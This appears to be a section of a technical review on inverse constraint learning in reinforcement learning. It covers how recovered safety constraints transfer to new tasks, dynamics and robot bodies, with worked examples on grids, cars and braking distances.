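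*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up to the work of Hugessen and colleagues, has a different gap. It applies the simpler approach to a small simulated car that must stay in the right-hand lane, using three seeds and 4 million steps. It compares the result with a policy rewarded only for speed, full inverse reinforcement learning without the known reward, and a hand-designed reward. On the larger track, the learned constraint nearly doubled the time in the correct lane compared with the speed reward alone, which is useful evidence that the constraint had an effect.

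The policies from the hand-designed reward and from full inverse reinforcement learning mostly stayed in the lane but barely moved. The policy from the hand-designed reward is therefore a poor substitute for one trained well under the true rule. The policy from the best of the three seeds also made a few turns on a real track, so the approach can work there, but this result doesn't measure how often it does.

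A frozen-constraint test should keep the robot and its environment the same as in the demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues showed that the recovered constraint depends on the dynamics of the system that produced the data, so a tester who also changed the robot could not tell a badly inferred constraint from one that was right for the original robot. Cho and colleagues test transfer instead, by training new policies under their learned constraints in new environments.

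## Testing the recovered constraint in new tasks and with new dynamics

A constraint that reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly can still fail when the task changes. Suppose a hospital robot always delivers through the left corridor because the floor of the right one is wet. A constraint that forbids everything outside the left corridor would keep the robot from reaching a ward off a third, dry corridor. A penalty just large enough to make the left corridor preferable may not keep the robot off the wet floor once the reward for speed doubles. A transfer test can expose both errors, so passing such a test is much stronger evidence of recovery than good behaviour in the original task.

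### How to run a transfer test

1. Save the recovered constraint and its budget, and stop updating them.
2. Change one thing: the reward, the starting position, the map or the agent's body. The true constraint has to keep its meaning.
3. Train a new policy from scratch in the changed task under the saved constraint.
4. Train two reference policies there, one with the true constraint and one with no constraint.
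5. Run all three, and report violations of the true constraint together with the reward.

In the new task, a policy with no constraint has to break the rule, because otherwise any constraint would pass the test. The test also has to measure reward because, as Yue and colleagues point out, a constraint can trivially keep a new policy safe by blocking everything the demonstrator didn't do. If the map changes, the constraint needs inputs that still identify what is forbidden. For example, if the rule is "stay out of water" and the water has moved, a constraint that takes only coordinates as input can't locate it.

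The tester also has to choose a budget. In the original task, they can set it to the demonstrator's cost, but a new task has no demonstrator. Kim and colleagues consider only constraints under which every demonstrator's total cost is at most zero, and then use a budget of zero in every task. Their costs can be negative, so a policy can incur some positive cost and still stay within budget. They have to assume that some policy can meet the budget.

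### Demonstrations from several tasks

Kim and colleagues show how badly a constraint from one task can fit others. A simulated four-legged ant crosses a maze from the left side to a cell in the rightmost column. It can walk through the walls, but each step inside one costs 1. There are ten tasks, with different goals. The published maps divide the maze into 100 cells, of which 36 are wall, and counting the marked cells gives these totals:

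| Source of the constraint | Wall cells found | Safe cells wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 |
| Average of ten single-task constraints | 36 | 16 |
| Maximum of ten single-task constraints | 36 | 33 |
| One constraint trained on all ten tasks | 36 | 0 |

The single-task constraint blocks seven of the ten cells in the goal column, so it would rule out most of the other tasks. Combining ten such constraints afterwards in either of these two ways doesn't help. Each task leaves much of the maze unvisited, and taking the maximum keeps every false wall from any of the ten constraints. Taking the minimum, which keeps a wall only if all ten constraints contain it, would be a more natural remedy, but the comparison doesn't include it.

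The last row shows that varied demonstrations produce a better map. The method had demonstrations from all ten tasks, so the row doesn't show how the map would perform on an eleventh. A tester could easily check this by training on nine tasks, testing on the tenth, and repeating this for each task in turn.

### New goals and different drivers

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, tested their method, CoCoRL, on tasks absent from the demonstrations. CoCoRL doesn't need to know the demonstrators' rewards. For each demonstrator, it calculates the average total of certain features, such as speed and crashes. It allows a new policy only if the policy's totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. If every cost is a weighted sum of these features and every demonstrator stayed within the budget, any allowed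 policy will too.

The first tests of CoCoRL used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. One test changed the goals, and another changed the dynamics from a grid where 20% of moves were random to one where none were. CoCoRL's policies were safe in both tests, over 100 random seeds. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which add a learned penalty to the reward, produced unsafe policies even when neither the goals nor the dynamics changed. An idealised imitator, which picks the best of the demonstrators' own policies for each new reward, matched CoCoRL when the goals changed but became unsafe when the dynamics did. This makes sense because the imitator reuses policies whose totals change under new dynamics, while CoCoRL restricts the totals themselves.

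The second set of tests used a simulated four-way intersection, with five seeds. To test a new task, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars that turned left or right, then rewarded a car for going straight. To test a new environment, they learned constraints among very defensive drivers and tested them among very aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe in both cases and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. The penalty methods usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances, and they violated the constraints much more often when the reward changed. Lindner and colleagues think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

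CoCoRL's safety record in the driving tests needs two qualifications. First, when its optimiser couldn't find an allowed policy, the car used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward, so in some of the safe runs the car never crossed. Lindner and colleagues plot how often this happened, and any such test should report it. Second, the features included indicators for crashing and leaving the road, so the method didn't have to discover that these events mattered.

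Kim and colleagues object more broadly that a learner restricted to mixtures of earlier behaviour may do very badly on a new task. The driving results suggest that this isn't always a problem if the demonstrations are varied enough. With few demonstrations, though, CoCoRL avoids violations partly by giving up reward.

### Newly generated environments

Cho and colleagues ran a larger transfer test of ILCL, their method for learning rules about the order of events. They trained a new policy for each recovered constraint in each new environment and ran every policy for 1,000 trajectories.

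| Task | What changed | Constraints × environments | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among coloured regions | Number, size and position of regions; a space 1.5 times larger | 10 × 10 | 100,000 |
| Wiping a surface | Surfaces with waves of different frequencies | 5 × 4 | 20,000 |
| Inserting a peg | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° either way, compared with at most 10° in training | 5 × 4 | 20,000 |

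The navigation task had two versions, each with its own rules and its own set of trajectories. The 100,000 trajectories come from only ten recovered constraints.

ILCL had the lowest violation rates in the new environments. Every rival method broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of trajectories, except the imitation method that got stuck in the wiping task. Much of this gap probably arises because several rival methods can't represent rules about the order of events.

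Cho and colleagues also ran a check that helps explain ILCL's 63.3% violation rate in the peg task. For one example in each task, they examined 1,000 trajectories that obeyed the recovered constraint and counted how many broke the true one. In the peg example, only 11.2% did, which suggests that the recovered constraint was fairly accurate and that most of the violations came from policies that failed to obey it. One example is not conclusive, but the check is easy to repeat and separates errors in the constraint from errors in the policy.

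Testing a recovered rule can also show that it is wrong. One navigation rule required the agent to visit red, green and blue regions in that order, and 18.5% of the trajectories that obeyed ILCL's version broke the true rule. The other navigation rule kept the agent at least 0.2 from red regions. ILCL recovered a distance of 0.205, and 1.3% of the trajectories that obeyed its version broke the true rule.

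The choice of inputs made transfer easier. Cho and colleagues gave every method features related to the true rule. In the peg task, they measured positions relative to the hole, so the rule "keep the peg in contact with the hole" has the same form at any tilt.

### New bodies

A constraint network that takes one robot's joint angles as input may not accept the state of a robot with a different number of legs. A test on a new body therefore needs inputs that both bodies share, such as position. Anwar and colleagues report that constraints learned by ICRL worked for new agents with different bodies or rewards, and only this transfer test distinguished ICRL from GAIL-Constraint.

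Position limits are easier to transfer to a new body, because a wall stays in the same place whichever agent is used. A limit on joint speed or tilt might have no equivalent on that body, so the tester would first have to decide how the rule applies to it.

### Can a reward penalty replace a constraint?

Researchers appear to disagree about whether a method needs to learn a separate constraint. Hugessen and colleagues, who reduced constraint inference to plain inverse reinforcement learning, argue that the learned penalty can still serve as a constraint in a new task if rescaled. Yue and colleagues compared reward correction, which adds a learned term to the reward, with inferring an explicit cost. They conclude that reward correction is simpler to learn but less safe to transfer.

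In their analysis, the upper bound on the number of samples needed to infer a cost is larger than the bound for the simpler approach by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This factor is about 11 for $\gamma=0.7$ and 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. Inferring a cost takes extra samples to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's. Because these are upper bounds, the actual difference may be smaller.

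Yue and colleagues illustrate the drawback of this simplicity with a grid of two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns 10 for reaching the top left. The middle cell of the left column is forbidden, and $\gamma$ is 0.7. From the cell just below the forbidden cell, going straight up is worth $0.7^2\times10=4.9$, and the detour through the right column is worth $0.7^4\times10=2.4$. A penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell reduces the value of going straight to 1.9, so the agent takes the detour, as the demonstrator did.

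Now suppose the goal's reward doubles to 20. Going straight is worth $9.8-3=6.8$ and the detour only 4.8, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. (Yue and colleagues also make some moves random, which lowers the value of the detour to 4.0.) With the penalty fixed at 3, the agent switches to the forbidden route once the goal is worth slightly more than 12.

The same penalty works if the learner treats it as a cost with a budget of zero. An algorithm such as PPO-Lagrange would then raise the multiplier until the detour had a higher penalized return than the straight path. With a goal reward of 20 and no random moves, any multiplier above about 1.7 restores the detour. The example is therefore an argument against transferring a *fixed* penalty, and Hugessen and colleagues propose a rescaled one.

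The experiments also transfer the correction without rescaling it. In four 7-by-7 grids, Yue and colleagues raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 and doubled the share of random moves to 10%. Policies trained with the old correction entered forbidden cells, while policies trained with the inferred costs avoided them and earned about as much as the demonstrator. Failure is unsurprising at a reward of 15, because the penalty was tuned for a reward of 1, but smaller changes can also cause it. In a test with a soft constraint, the correction was safe up to a reward of 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6.

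On Half-Cheetah, the reward was multiplied by 1.1 and noise was added to the robot's observations. The reward correction again failed to prevent violations, and the inferred cost transferred better. Because both changes were made at once and only three seeds were run, it's hard to tell which change caused the failure.

The two positions are therefore compatible. An experiment could distinguish between them by freezing a learned penalty and an inferred cost, then training new policies under each with the same constrained learner, which would set the multiplier itself.

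### What rescaling can and can't repair

An example with a soft constraint shows why the scale has to vary between tasks. Suppose a budget lets the agent take a short cut in half of its runs, and the short cut earns 1 extra unit of reward in one task and 5 in another. An agent that maximises reward minus penalty will mix the two routes only if they are equally good. The penalty therefore has to be exactly 1 in the first task and 5 in the second, so no single penalty works for both. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that one shared penalty may not exist, even when the rewards are known. Kim and colleagues reply that this result doesn't apply to their method, because it scales the shared constraint separately for each task.

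Rescaling can't help if the penalty is in the wrong place. A correction that can take either sign might add a bonus along the detour instead of penalising the forbidden cell, and in a new task the agent could follow that bonus even if the goal lay elsewhere. Hugessen and colleagues recommend keeping learned costs positive partly for this reason, so that a constraint can only discourage visits to states. A positive cost on safe states that the new task requires would still hinder the agent at any scale.

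For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that inferred costs keep blocking forbidden actions in a new task, but the proof covers only actions that would have earned extra reward in both the original task and the new one. It doesn't cover a forbidden route that would earn extra reward only after the goal moves.

With soft constraints, a change in dynamics alone can prevent a learned constraint from transferring. In another of their examples, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring discounting. The method learns a cost of 0.85, which correctly rules out the direct route. In the new environment, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The route's true expected cost is 0.9, still over budget, but its expected cost under the learned constraint is 0.765, so the constraint wrongly allows it.

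### Why the learned boundary depends on the dynamics

Even a perfect method may recover a boundary that belongs partly to the demonstrator's vehicle. Control engineers distinguish the failure set $F$, where the rule is already broken, from its backward reachable tube, the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. With disturbances such as wind, the precise definition is

$$\mathrm{BRT}(F)=\{s:\ \text{for every policy, some disturbance leads from } s \text{ into } F\}.$$

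The proof by Qadri and colleagues that inverse constraint learning recovers this tube starts from the fact that safe demonstrations can't distinguish avoiding $F$ from avoiding the tube. The rest of the proof concerns a classifier trained to separate the learner's states from the demonstrator's. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the shares of time that each spends in state $s$, the best possible classifier assigns the cost

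$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

An unconstrained learner with some randomness visits every state, so the cost is infinite exactly where the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube, the cost is infinite throughout the tube and nowhere else.

Real demonstrators fall short of this, but if they perform many tasks, only their combined coverage matters.

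For example, a car that travels at speed $v$ and decelerates at $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. If a wall ahead is closer than that, the car will hit it.

| Speed | Boundary when braking at 5 m/s² | Boundary when braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 25 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 6.25 m |
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m |

The learned boundary differs between the two cars even though the wall is in the same place. Suppose a tester scores both cars' constraints against the wall alone, over distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s. A perfectly recovered tube has a squared error of about 0.13 for the first car and 0.08 for the second. An empty map has an error of 0, because every point on this grid is in front of the wall. The empty map therefore scores better than the correct tube, although it is useless.

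### Moving a constraint between vehicles

If the car with strong brakes uses the other car's constraint, it becomes too cautious. At 20 m/s it has to stay at least 40 m from the wall, although 25 m would be enough. If it starts 30 m away at that speed, it could stop safely, but no policy satisfies the constraint.

In the opposite direction, from stronger brakes to weaker ones, the result depends on how the car uses the constraint. If the brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s², a simple controller that brakes only on reaching the 25 m boundary at 20 m/s would hit the wall at about 12 m/s. A learner that trains with the weaker brakes would do better, because it would find that it has to start braking 40 m from the wall to stay outside the boundary at every later speed. Qadri and colleagues warn that a less agile system can also become too cautious under a transferred constraint, because it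 has to avoid every state that would force it into the other system's tube. There is no extra caution in this example, because the car with weaker brakes needs 40 m to stop anyway.

Qadri and colleagues tested recovery of the tube with a simulated car and a round obstacle. An agile version of the car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as a less agile one. They calculated the true tube for each version on a grid with 200 points per dimension, then learned a constraint from about 200 tasks. The less agile car had the larger tube. Judged by eye, the learned sets resembled the tubes, but the published accuracy, precision and recall don't measure that match because, according to the caption, they compare the learned set with the obstacle. They analysed transfer between vehicles only in theory and didn't train one car under the other's constraint.

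*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, builds on this result. A control barrier function gives each state a safety score, and a filter changes a controller's commands as little as possible to keep the score from falling below zero. The method uses a learned constraint to label states as safe or unsafe, then trains the barrier function on those labels.

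Its results fit the theory. In one test, a robot could stop instantly, so the tube was the obstacle itself. The learned constraint marked the obstacle correctly, but it also marked distant areas with few demonstrations. For an inverted pendulum, the constraint marked most failure states and also states that lead to failure. Pendulum filters trained on the learned labels performed about as well as those trained on correct labels, but a simulated quadrotor crashed in 17.1% of runs with the learned labels and 1.5% with correct labels. Each system had the same dynamics in the demonstrations and the tests, so these results don't establish that a constraint transfers to another vehicle.

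### Scoring and reusing a tube

A tester who can calculate the tube should score the recovered constraint against both the tube and the failure set. When the state has too many variables to calculate the tube on a grid, the tester can start a simulated robot in a state that the constraint marks as unsafe and hand control to a policy trained with the true constraint. If that policy reliably keeps the robot safe, the mark is false. If it fails, the state may belong to the tube, or the policy may not be good enough.

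A constraint can be easier to reuse if its inputs don't depend on the vehicle. A network that receives only the distance to the wall can't learn a boundary that changes with speed. If the demonstrations show slow cars close to the wall, the network would have to allow those distances at every speed, so the learned boundary would be close to the wall. The new vehicle's policy then has to learn the braking distance during training.

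Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint marks. With the two cars above, this gives a boundary of 25 m at 20 m/s, which is still the edge of the tube for the car with the better brakes. The boundary approaches the wall only if some demonstrator can stop almost instantly. The combined constraint also omits any dangerous state that even one of the learned constraints misses.
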